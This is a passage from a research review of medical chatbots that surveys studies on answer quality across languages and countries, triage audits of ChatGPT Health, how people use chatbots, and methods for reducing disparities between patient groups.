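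Accuracy hardly changed with language, and every model had a median score of 5 out of 5 in both languages. The specialists measured actionability with a seven-item checklist, so 43% means the answer met three items and 29% means it met two. They also counted minor omissions related to safety.

| Model | Median actionability, English | Median actionability, Chinese | Answers with a minor safety omission, English (of 36) | Answers with a minor safety omission, Chinese (of 36) |
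|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 43% | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29% | 29% | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 43% | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 43% | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 29% | 43% | 2 | 1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 29% | 29% | 1 | 2 |

ChatGPT and Claude gave less actionable answers in Chinese than in English, although their median scores stayed the same. The median scores for DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese models, rose. Omissions doubled from 8 in English to 16 in Chinese. ChatGPT and Claude each went from one omission to five, but an increase of that size in a single model could easily be chance. The specialists did not judge any answer unsafe because of an omission.

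These results differ from MIRA's, where the OpenAI and Anthropic models did better in Chinese. The two studies used different model versions, questions and scorers, so it is hard to tell why. Together they give little support to the idea that answers are always fuller in either English or Chinese.

*HealMed* also had ten models write free-form answers, which another model scored from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the better-resourced languages and 4.35 in the others, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. The other eight models did worse in the lower-resource languages. Across the ten models, 50% of Swahili answers had problems with medical terms, and 17% were in the wrong language or mixed two languages. For Zulu, the figures were 64% and 31%. A patient may be unable to use an answer with these problems even if all the facts are there.

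Average scores in the better-resourced languages were only 0.09 to 0.27 points below English. Differences that small mean little, because the model judge scored Japanese answers 0.76 points lower than medical experts did. The team checked the judge against experts in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, but not in English, Swahili or Zulu.

### Spanish-speaking patients in the United States

Spanish has plenty of training text, and its losses in *HealMed* were small. There is less evidence on the questions that patients ask. In *Linguistic disparities in artificial intelligence-generated patient education for total hip arthroplasty*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Microsoft Copilot ten common questions about hip replacement in English and Spanish. Medical experts fluent in the languages graded the answers from 1 to 4 for reliability and appropriateness. Spanish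 answers scored lower overall (p = 0.014). All three models scored lower in Spanish, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

The pilot's ten questions are too few to estimate the gap precisely, and newer models have since replaced all three that it tested. The grades also combine false statements with other faults, so they don't show whether Spanish speakers received wrong information or just less information.

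In March 2024, Cheng, Anampa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions*, gave six chatbots 15 Spanish-language Google searches from the United States about breast, prostate and colon cancer. Two oncologists who are native Spanish speakers rated the answers 3.5 out of 5 for quality, but only 36% for actionability. The answers were at a ninth-grade reading level, while the American Medical Association recommends sixth grade or below. Paid chatbots gave longer answers than free ones, but not clearly better ones overall.

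Cheng and colleagues didn't ask the same questions in English, and they cite earlier work that found low actionability in English answers too. The Spanish answers may therefore have been no less actionable than English ones. One reply to a search about breast cancer symptoms quoted the American Cancer Society on screening but listed a Mexican association and an Argentine local government as its sources. The search gave no indication of which country's advice the person needed.

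Hospitals, which have legal duties to patients with limited English, may also use AI to translate what their staff write. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 sets of instructions to be accurate. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* compared AI with professional translators on 34 sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. Across four languages, the AI translations scored lower than the professional ones for both fluency (2.98 versus 3.90) and adequacy (3.81 versus 4.56). Good results in Spanish therefore may not extend to patients who speak other languages.

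### Advice for the wrong country

Even a patient who writes perfect English can get an answer that is right only in another country. Google researchers tested this in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). They compared the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, and built 731 pairs of cases on points where the two disagree. The prompt named the patient's region.

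Seven Gemini models followed the right guidance about 69% of the time for the US versions and 58% for the international ones. In some international cases, the models used British terms such as "999" for an ambulance but applied US criteria for diagnosis or treatment. The error is harder to notice because the answer looks local.

Web search improved the international results by 4.2 percentage points and made little difference to the US ones. Giving the models the correct edition raised the scores to 82% for US cases and 77% for international ones. So about half of the 11-point gap seems to come from the models lacking the right guidance. The other half remained even with the guidance in the prompt, perhaps because the models misapplied it.

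The gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller, because Bergamaschi and colleagues chose cases where the guidance differs. One of the seven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded all the answers, including its own. It agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of 200 answers, but the team had used the same 200 scenarios to tune it, so it could agree less often on new cases.

Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of country from that of language in *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*. Four of the researchers, each in a different country, asked ChatGPT-4.5 about the same 54 invented cases of bowel cancer screening or follow-up. The researchers in Italy and Romania asked in both English and the local language.

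| Country and language | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, English | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| United Kingdom, English | 30 | 17 | 7 |
| Italy, English | 34 | 15 | 5 |
| Italy, Italian | 35 | 14 | 5 |
| Romania, English | 22 | 32 | 0 |
| Romania, Romanian | 22 | 32 | 0 |

Switching language made almost no difference, but the number of fully correct answers ranged from 22 to 34 between countries. Romania had the fewest fully correct answers but no incorrect ones, so its patients wouldn't necessarily have fared worst. The comparison also depends on who judged the answers, because Italy and Romania lacked detailed guidelines for some cases, so local surgeons had to decide what counted as correct.

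Tests can also penalise advice that is right locally. Bui and colleagues describe a study by Dey and colleagues of a chatbot for women in India. HealthBench, an OpenAI test that scores answers against physicians' checklists, marked the chatbot down because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. It also penalised breastfeeding advice for omitting a US federal law. However, *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that most HealthBench scenarios apply to Japan without changes.

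Medical professionals disagree about whether answers should vary by language. In the survey by Bui and colleagues of 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States, 65% of German medical professionals wanted the same answer in every language, while 57% of American ones wanted answers adapted to the culture of the language. Neither option separates advice that applies everywhere from advice that depends on where the patient lives. A drug's side effects are the same in Madrid and Buenos Aires, so both answers should include a warning about them. The recommended screening age may differ between the two cities, but patients in both write in Spanish, so the chatbot needs the patient's location.

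### Writing in imperfect English

Many people who speak another language ask questions in English anyway. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of AI in kidney care, cites a study in which GPT-4 remained highly accurate despite misspellings and incomplete sentences. But in the MIT experiments, typos and extra spaces made advice less consistent, and Zhou and colleagues found that the least fluent prompts got lower-quality answers.

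When patients write in English as a second language, a wrong word that is spelled correctly may be more dangerous than a typo. In Spain, for example, "constipado" means having a cold. If a Spanish patient with a cold writes "I have been constipated for a week", the sentence is correct English, so the chatbot will probably give advice about constipation. The patient would avoid this problem by writing in Spanish.

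Multilingual tests usually compare a well-written question in another language with a well-written question in English, but a patient with limited English can't write the second one. This weakens the advice to ask in English, even for models that do better in it. Leading commercial models do only slightly worse in Spanish or Chinese, which suggests that patients who speak those languages and have limited English should usually write in their own language. For a Zulu speaker using a small open model, imperfect English may still be the better choice.

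## Tests of released health chatbots and of people using them

Most of the experiments so far sent prompts straight to a model. Patients use a finished product with its own instructions and safety messages, then decide what to do with the reply. Testing the model alone would miss problems that arise from the product or from how patients act on its advice.

### The audit of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health section within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai began testing it through the website, as an ordinary user would. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. They then varied four details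 in every combination, which gave 16 versions of each of the 60 vignettes and 960 conversations in total. The details were the patient's race (Black or not stated), whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance or transport, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had independently set the right level from published guidelines, and they agreed almost perfectly. Half the vignettes had a single right answer, and the table shows the results for these. The other half were borderline cases with two acceptable answers.

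| Right advice | Vignettes | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The chatbot did worst at the two extremes of urgency. In 52% of emergencies (33 conversations), it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

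The 52% error rate comes from only four vignettes about two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot recommended the emergency department in all 128 of the added cases, which brought the error rate across all six illnesses down to 17%. Neither rate estimates how often the chatbot misses real emergencies, because that depends on which illnesses its users have.

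The same reviewer pointed out that 960 conversations are not 960 separate tests if the changes to the patient barely affect the answer.

### How large a racial gap the audit could have missed

The team compared under-triage in the 14 vignettes that needed care within 48 hours. In the 30 borderline vignettes, they counted how often the advice differed from that given for the basic version of the case. The table shows the rate without and with each change to the patient.

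| Change | Under-triage | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Borderline advice changed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 9.6% → 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
| Woman | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 7.5% → 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |
| Barrier to care | 17.0% → 14.3% | 0.51 (0.13–1.95) | 7.1% → 9.6% | 1.63 (0.73–3.64) |
| Friend or relative plays down symptoms | 17.9% → 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07–1.30) | 3.3% → 13.3% | 11.7 (3.7–36.6) |

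Only the last result, for borderline cases, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the intervals for race, sex and barriers to care are very wide. If the chatbot under-triages 20% of White patients with a particular illness, the interval for race is compatible with it under-triaging from 11% to 65% of Black patients with the same illness. The interval for sex is identical. With the same 20% baseline, the range for patients facing a barrier to care is 3% to 33%.

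The average racial gap across the 14 vignettes is less uncertain, because the chatbot under-triaged nobody in most of them. A simple calculation that treats every answer as independent gives a range from 7 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 12 points more, which would still be serious. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept in their reply to the reviewers that the wide interval reflects "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity".

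The small difference came entirely from one vignette. When the patient with ketoacidosis supplied lab results, the chatbot under-triaged four of the eight versions that described the patient as Black and one of the eight that didn't state a race. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias. Running that vignette a few hundred more times would be an easy way to check whether the difference is real.

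The prompts also never described anyone as White, so the audit compared a racial label with no label. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team's planned tests include use in languages other than English.

### When a friend says it is nothing

The effect of a friend's reassurance is unlikely to be due to chance. The audit ran each version only once, so it did not directly measure how often answers change by chance. But the 3.3% of borderline answers that changed without reassurance already include chance variation, along with any effects of race, sex and barriers.

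The odds ratio of 11.7 makes the effect look more alarming than it is. In the borderline cases, reassurance mainly made the advice less stable. Only 21 of the 40 changes in advice, counting those with and without reassurance, were towards less urgent care, and only three of 480 answers recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered safe.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) later tested other models on all 16 versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, using the vignettes that listed only symptoms and history. GPT-5.2 always recommended emergency care. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 13 of 16 conversations without reassurance but in only 3 of 16 with it. So reassurance can also change a model's advice in an emergency, although this was a small test of two cases.

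If relatives more often tell people in some demographic groups that their symptoms are nothing, and those people repeat this to the chatbot, they could get less urgent advice even if they never mention their race or sex.

### OpenAI's reply and the retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the audit's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". This is a fair objection to the prompt, which told the chatbot to answer with a single letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

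Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format matters. They gave the basic version of the 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. With the original prompt, 17% of the models' answers to the four emergency vignettes recommended care that wasn't urgent enough. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the same four. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with one letter.

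In every free-text "miss", the model advised seeing someone the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who checked two of these answers considered both safe. The 52% figure therefore depends heavily on how the audit asked for and scored the advice. But the retest doesn't show that normal conversation makes chatbots safer, since the models' overall accuracy was slightly lower with free text (78.7%) than with the original prompt (81.8%). Nobody answered the models' follow-up questions, so OpenAI's main point remains untested.

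The free-text answers also raise a problem of equality. About 60% of them gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report, such as going to hospital if blood sugar is above 250. Patients can't follow that advice unless they have a glucose meter and know how to read it.

### What people achieve with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a person has to describe the case to a chatbot and interpret the reply. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who could use any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

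| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group at identifying medical conditions or choosing a course of action. Their accuracy in identifying conditions was about 60 percentage points lower than that of the models alone. The gap was smaller for the course of action, mainly because the models alone were right only a little more than half the time.

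The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes three problems in communication between users and chatbots. Users often didn't know which facts the model needed. Small differences in how they asked questions led to very different answers. The replies often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart.

All three problems could plausibly be worse for people with less schooling or those using a second language. The trial's abstract doesn't break down the results by education or first language, so it can't show whether they are. The trial also used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts.

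Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures, which is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks such as *DischargeSim*. Simulated patients may cooperate in ways that worried people do not.

### Equal answers, unequal decisions

A patient can lose out before the chatbot answers, by leaving out a fact, or afterwards, by misreading the advice. In an invented example, a chatbot gives the right advice 95% of the time if the patient mentions the key symptom and 40% of the time otherwise. Patient A mentions it 90% of the time and correctly follows right advice 90% of the time. For patient B, the figures are 60% and 70%. If neither recovers from wrong advice, their chances of making the right decision are:

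A: (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40) × 0.90 = 81%

B: (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40) × 0.70 = 51%

An audit that typed in the full case for both patients would find the chatbot right 95% of the time for each. Even if B mentioned the key symptom as often as A and so got equally good answers, B would make the right decision only 63% of the time.

In the ChatGPT Health audit's vignettes with one right answer, the chatbot was correct 77.9% of the time when it was given lab results and other findings, and 54.6% of the time when it wasn't. Most of the difference came from patients who could safely have stayed at home. The chatbot told 34% of them to see a doctor when it had the findings and 95% when it didn't. A patient who has had no recent tests, perhaps because of the cost, is therefore more likely to be told to see a doctor.

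*CARE-Bench* (2026) reveals a patient's facts in stages to test whether the advice changes as it should when new information arrives. Varying which fact comes last would show which omissions matter most.

In *DischargeSim*, chatbots gave simulated patients with low and high health literacy similarly accurate and complete explanations. But high-literacy patients still got better responses on several other qualities of the conversation, a difference that checking only the facts would have missed.

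The same mistake can also do more harm to some patients than to others. The opinion paper *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues, 2026) argues that people without a regular clinician have nobody to catch a chatbot's error. A patient who is due to see a doctor in two days may act on bad advice only until then, while someone with no doctor may act on it for months.

### Real conversations

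People do leave out important facts when they use chatbots on their own. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected 11,000 real health conversations and found examples of missing context, as well as leading questions that invite the chatbot to agree. The conversations average just over two user messages each (about 25,000 in total), which leaves few chances to fill in a missing fact.

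For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 health conversations. This gave them a rarer kind of data, real conversations linked to the user's age and gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. They counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less. Between 21% and 26% of conversations were high-risk, depending on the country.

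In India, Brazil and Pakistan, the rates of high-risk conversations were statistically indistinguishable for women and men. In Nigeria, 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. Differences in what they asked could explain some of this gap. Nigerian women asked about a dependant in 11% of their health conversations and men in 1%, and advice that is harmless for an adult can be dangerous for an infant. A few heavy users could also have driven the result, since the 159 Nigerian users had a mean of about 19 health conversations each but a median of six.

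The researchers then scored 5,657 of the conversations again, this time telling the judge what the user had revealed in earlier chats. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe became high-risk. Advice on fasting, for example, may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. After adjustment for topic and original score, conversations with users aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to become high-risk as those with users aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to the illnesses and medicines that older users had mentioned, which can make an identical answer less safe for them, and not to ChatGPT treating them differently.

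But part of the increase may come from the scoring instructions, which allowed the judge to take off a point for users with many vulnerabilities and add one for users with strong resources. No clinician checked the scores. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but this check could not reveal dangerous answers that the judge had missed. Participants reported only their age and gender, so the study can't compare results by education or first language.

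### A hospital experiment and a developer's data

In an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before seeing a doctor. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, and users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital.

The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Consistent with this, offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Among those who used it, the estimated effects were a 27-point decrease for prescriptions and a 16-point increase for tests.

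Chen and colleagues could not determine whether patients were better off overall, since some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others useful. They found that the effects did not spread from patients with access to the chatbot to the same doctors' other patients. If such a chatbot is beneficial, older and unemployed patients will benefit less because they use it less, even if its answers are equally good for everyone.

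Developers have the data to check this in their own products. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Infermedica, report in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* on 116,890 completed sessions with two of the company's symptom checkers. One was a questionnaire and the other a chatbot built on the same medical engine. Women made up 71% of questionnaire users and 64% of chatbot users, and chatbot users were spread more evenly across age groups.

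The report's main outcomes were who used each tool, how they used it and whether they intended to follow the advice. Accuracy was not a main outcome, so the study does not show whether the advice was equally good for each group. It covers only people who used the English version and finished the session. The completion rate was 73% for the questionnaire and 54% for the chatbot. If people with weak English or low health literacy were more likely to give up, the data would leave out the patients who had the most trouble.

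Even correct advice may not change what people do. Among chatbot users who were advised to go to the emergency room and answered a follow-up question, 24% said they intended to go. To show that a chatbot works equally well for different groups of patients, a developer would need to report at least how many patients in each group finish the chat, how often the advice they get is right, and how many act on it.

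### Which patients get which model

Patients who use the same brand of chatbot don't always use the same model. According to the audit's log, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, in January 2026. In several of the experiments above, the choice of model mattered more than the patient's wording or identity, so OpenAI's use of a stronger model for paying users could create larger gaps than the ones most audits look for.

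The evidence on smaller models is mixed. In the donated conversations, smaller "mini" models gave high-risk answers more often than the full-size versions. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*. A small model, o1-mini, did best, with 74% correct. Newer models were no better overall than older ones.

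Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that risk rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. But users weren't randomly assigned to models, and longer conversations are more likely to be scored as risky. If every answer has a 5% chance of being risky, a conversation with three answers has a 14% chance of containing at least one risky answer, and a conversation with six has a 26% chance. A model that has longer conversations will therefore look more dangerous even if each answer is just as safe. The researchers suggest longer conversations as one possible reason for the rise.

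To estimate how the difference between free and paid plans affects patients, researchers would need each plan's error rate on the same questions and the share of each patient group on each plan. Suppose the free model gives wrong advice 10% of the time and the paid one 5%, and that 90% of low-income users and 60% of high-income users are on the free plan. Low-income users would then get wrong advice 9.5% of the time and high-income users 8.0%. A counterfactual audit of either model would not detect this gap, because it comes from which model each group uses.

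## Attempts to close the gap

A gap between two groups of patients can shrink because the worse-served group gets better answers or because the better-served group gets worse ones. Suppose a chatbot is right for 80% of one group and 70% of another. One update changes these figures to 80% and 78%, and another to 62% and 60%. Both cut the gap from ten points to two, but the second makes the answers worse for both groups. Judging a remedy therefore requires each group's score before and after, which many studies don't report.

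### Rewriting the patient's account

Singh and colleagues tested eight remedies on the same exam cases as in their main experiment, in which models did worse when patients told the story in their own voices. The table gives average accuracy for 11 of the 12 models.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
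| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewriting the account as a clinical case | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Putting the facts into a fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Form, plus a reasoning step | 55.4% | 51.3% | 4.1 |
| Form, reasoning step and medical calculators | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |
| Original account and form together | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 |

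When models were instructed not to let a patient's language style, health literacy or culture influence them, the accuracy gap between the clinical and patient voices shrank by 14%. This was almost entirely because accuracy fell by 1.3 points for the clinical voice, while it barely changed for the patient voices. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy for all voices but did not significantly narrow the gap in any model.

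Rewriting halved the gap, and the reduction was significant in eight of the 11 models. It takes two steps:

1. The model gets the patient's account and writes it up as a short clinical case in the third person. The prompt tells it to keep every symptom (including those the patient denies), number, medicine, home remedy and test result. It should drop money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor, add nothing, and suggest no diagnosis.
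2. The same model answers the question from the rewritten case, without seeing the patient's own words.

Accuracy rose by 3.9 points for the patient voices and fell by 1.2 points for the clinical voice, so about three-quarters of the narrowing of the gap came from more accurate answers to the patient voices.

However, step-by-step reasoning was just as accurate as rewriting for the patient voices (58.6%) and more accurate for the clinical voice. Rewriting has a smaller gap only because it does worse on the clinical cases. Step-by-step reasoning is the better choice if the only goal is to get the most diagnoses right.

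Rewriting corrected more of the errors that the patient's voice seems to cause than step-by-step reasoning did. When a model had been right for the clinical voice but wrong for a patient voice, rewriting fixed the answer 57% of the time and reasoning 41%. Reasoning must have made up the difference on other cases. The two methods may therefore work well together. Singh and colleagues suggest combining them as a next step but did not test this.

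The fixed form closed about as much of the gap as rewriting, but it was 7.1 points less accurate overall and less accurate with every model. This was partly because it lost more facts. According to a model judge, the form kept 72% to 73% of the facts in the patient voices, while the rewritten cases kept 81% to 84%. The form had no field for home remedies or exposures, and its prompt included an instruction to remove references to herbal tea and other traditional medicine. Removing these references could be dangerous because some herbal products interact with prescribed drugs.

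Part of rewriting's benefit came from the test setup, which gave the model the exam's own question in the second step, while a model answering directly often got only the patient's version. In the 207 cases where both patient accounts already contained the exam's wording, rewriting still narrowed the gap by 3.3 points.

Some systems may not need this remedy. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested eight models on 400 real cases, each written in six styles and two languages. Style made no meaningful difference to the diagnosis when the prompt included all the medical facts. Singh's patient accounts also included all the facts, so the two results partly conflict.

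### Details the patient never gave

The models were told to add nothing, but they often filled gaps with details that a clinical case usually contains. In 34% of the rewritten patient accounts, they added an age in years that the patient had not given, and half of these ages were off by eight years or more. They also added vital signs, lab values or doses that weren't in the account, and did so more often for the patients the method is supposed to help, in 29% of rewrites of the socioeconomic voice and 19% of those of the cultural voice, compared with 8% for the clinical voice.

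The models also added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies". This may be harmless in an exam, but in a medical record it could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to. Singh and colleagues found that each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. They recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician and allowing only values that appear in them. A simple program could check the numbers, but it would not catch an invented statement about allergies.

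Gemma 3 12B invented details in 5% of its rewrites of patient accounts, and Ministral 8B did so in 39%. The medical model OpenBioLLM, which the table leaves out, could not reliably follow the rewriting instructions, and its accuracy fell by 38 points. If the average included it, rewriting would lower overall accuracy by 1.2 points instead of raising it by 2.2. A hospital would have to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

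### Asking the model to set aside irrelevant facts

A short addition to the prompt did much more to close the gap in a small study from December 2025. *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) used one case about diagnosing epilepsy and one about treating it. Each case had two versions, one with an affluent man and one with a poor woman whom the prompt described in degrading terms, such as "smells terrible". The added sentence asked the model to imagine that the irrelevant facts were different and then to answer with those facts removed.

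Six models answered each version ten times without the sentence and ten times with it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each case.

| Model | Diagnosis, man | Diagnosis, woman | Treatment, man | Treatment, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 70 → 80 | 0 → 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 → 100 | 50 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 70 → 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 → 100 | 30 → 0 | 100 → 70 | 20 → 60 |
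| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 → 10 | 0 → 20 | 10 → 30 | 30 → 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 → 80 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 20 | 10 → 0 |
| All six | 58 → 68 | 13 → 42 | 63 → 67 | 38 → 58 |

On average, results improved for both patients, and more for the woman, but the changes varied widely between models. Gemini accounts for much of the improvement in diagnosis. Without it, the diagnosis gap narrows only from 40 points to 32. Grok's diagnosis gap disappeared mainly because its accuracy for the man fell sharply. Kimi's gap grew from 40 points to 50, even though its accuracy for the woman improved. With only ten answers per cell, some of the smaller changes, such as Sonnet's fall from 30% to 0%, could be due to chance.

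The sentence doesn't specify which facts the model should treat as irrelevant, and this isn't always obvious. The woman in the diagnosis case comes from Mexico, where tapeworm infection of the brain is a known cause of seizures. Her normal scan makes this less likely, but a careful doctor might still consider it. The two versions also differed in sex, nationality and wealth all at once, so the study can't show which of these the sentence helped with.

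It is unclear why this sentence worked better than Singh's instruction. The models were much larger and used extended reasoning. They were also told to strip down the case before answering, which is more like rewriting than like an order to ignore the patient's style.

### Training the model

Developers can also try to train the bias out of a model. Two methods use medical questions that differ only in the patient's identity. *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (2024) introduced EquityGuard, which changes the patient's sex, race or social circumstances in a question and trains the model to represent the versions similarly. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024) uses a second model to add random demographic details to neutral questions. The model being trained writes two candidate answers to each question and then learns from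 a ranking of them. The aim is for a patient's race, for example, not to change how their pain is treated.

A model trained only for consistency could learn to give every patient the same incomplete answer, so developers also have to reward good answers.

*EQPO* (2025) instead gives more weight to under-represented groups when training models that read medical images as well as text. In one model, the largest gap between groups in diagnostic performance was 42.7% smaller than after standard training. In another, some disparities narrowed by 27.2% compared with other bias-reduction methods. The overall score also rose by 12.5%, so the gap didn't narrow because every group did worse, although one group still could have. These results concern diagnosis, so they don't show whether a chatbot's explanations would become more complete.

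Training a model on ordinary medical cases may also help. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training it on about 117,000 children's emergency cases, most of them with urgency ratings from nurses. The researchers added one detail at a time, such as insurance or housing, to 352 real past cases. These additions changed 16.0% of the urgency ratings before training and 5.3% after. Both versions had instructions to disregard these details, which is more evidence that an instruction alone is not enough.

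A model could also pass this test by ignoring all new information. To rule that out, the researchers added serious symptoms to the same cases. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency every time, up from 86% before training.

The test doesn't show whether the worse-served patients benefited, and the direction of the changes makes that hard to guess. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an added detail made the rating less or more urgent.

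| Added detail | Less urgent, before | More urgent, before | Less urgent, after | More urgent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Stable housing | 18.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Homeless or unstable housing | 2.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Before training, needing an interpreter or being homeless mostly made a child's rating more urgent, so training mainly removed that extra urgency. Whether this made the ratings better or worse depends on whether the extra urgency was warranted. To find out, the researchers would need to report how often the ratings were correct for each group. They also cite evidence that emergency department triage ratings differ by race and language, and a model trained on nurses' ratings could learn those differences from other clues in the notes.

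### Asking for complete answers

The remedies so far aim to get the diagnosis or level of urgency right. Xu and colleagues, who had found that questions with low-literacy wording got less complete answers on their MIRA benchmark, tried to improve the explanations. With medical experts, they wrote a long system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's question. They instructed the chatbot to let a user's writing style affect the wording of an answer but not its medical content. They also told it to answer directly, explain things plainly, include warning signs and specific next steps, and leave out stock disclaimers.

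They ran all 4,320 MIRA questions again with this prompt. Lower scores are better, and 1 is the best possible.

| Model | Information loss, before | Information loss, after | Change in actionability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.32 | 2.14 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.25 | 2.12 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | 2.88 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.30 | 2.27 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.16 | 2.21 | −0.05 |

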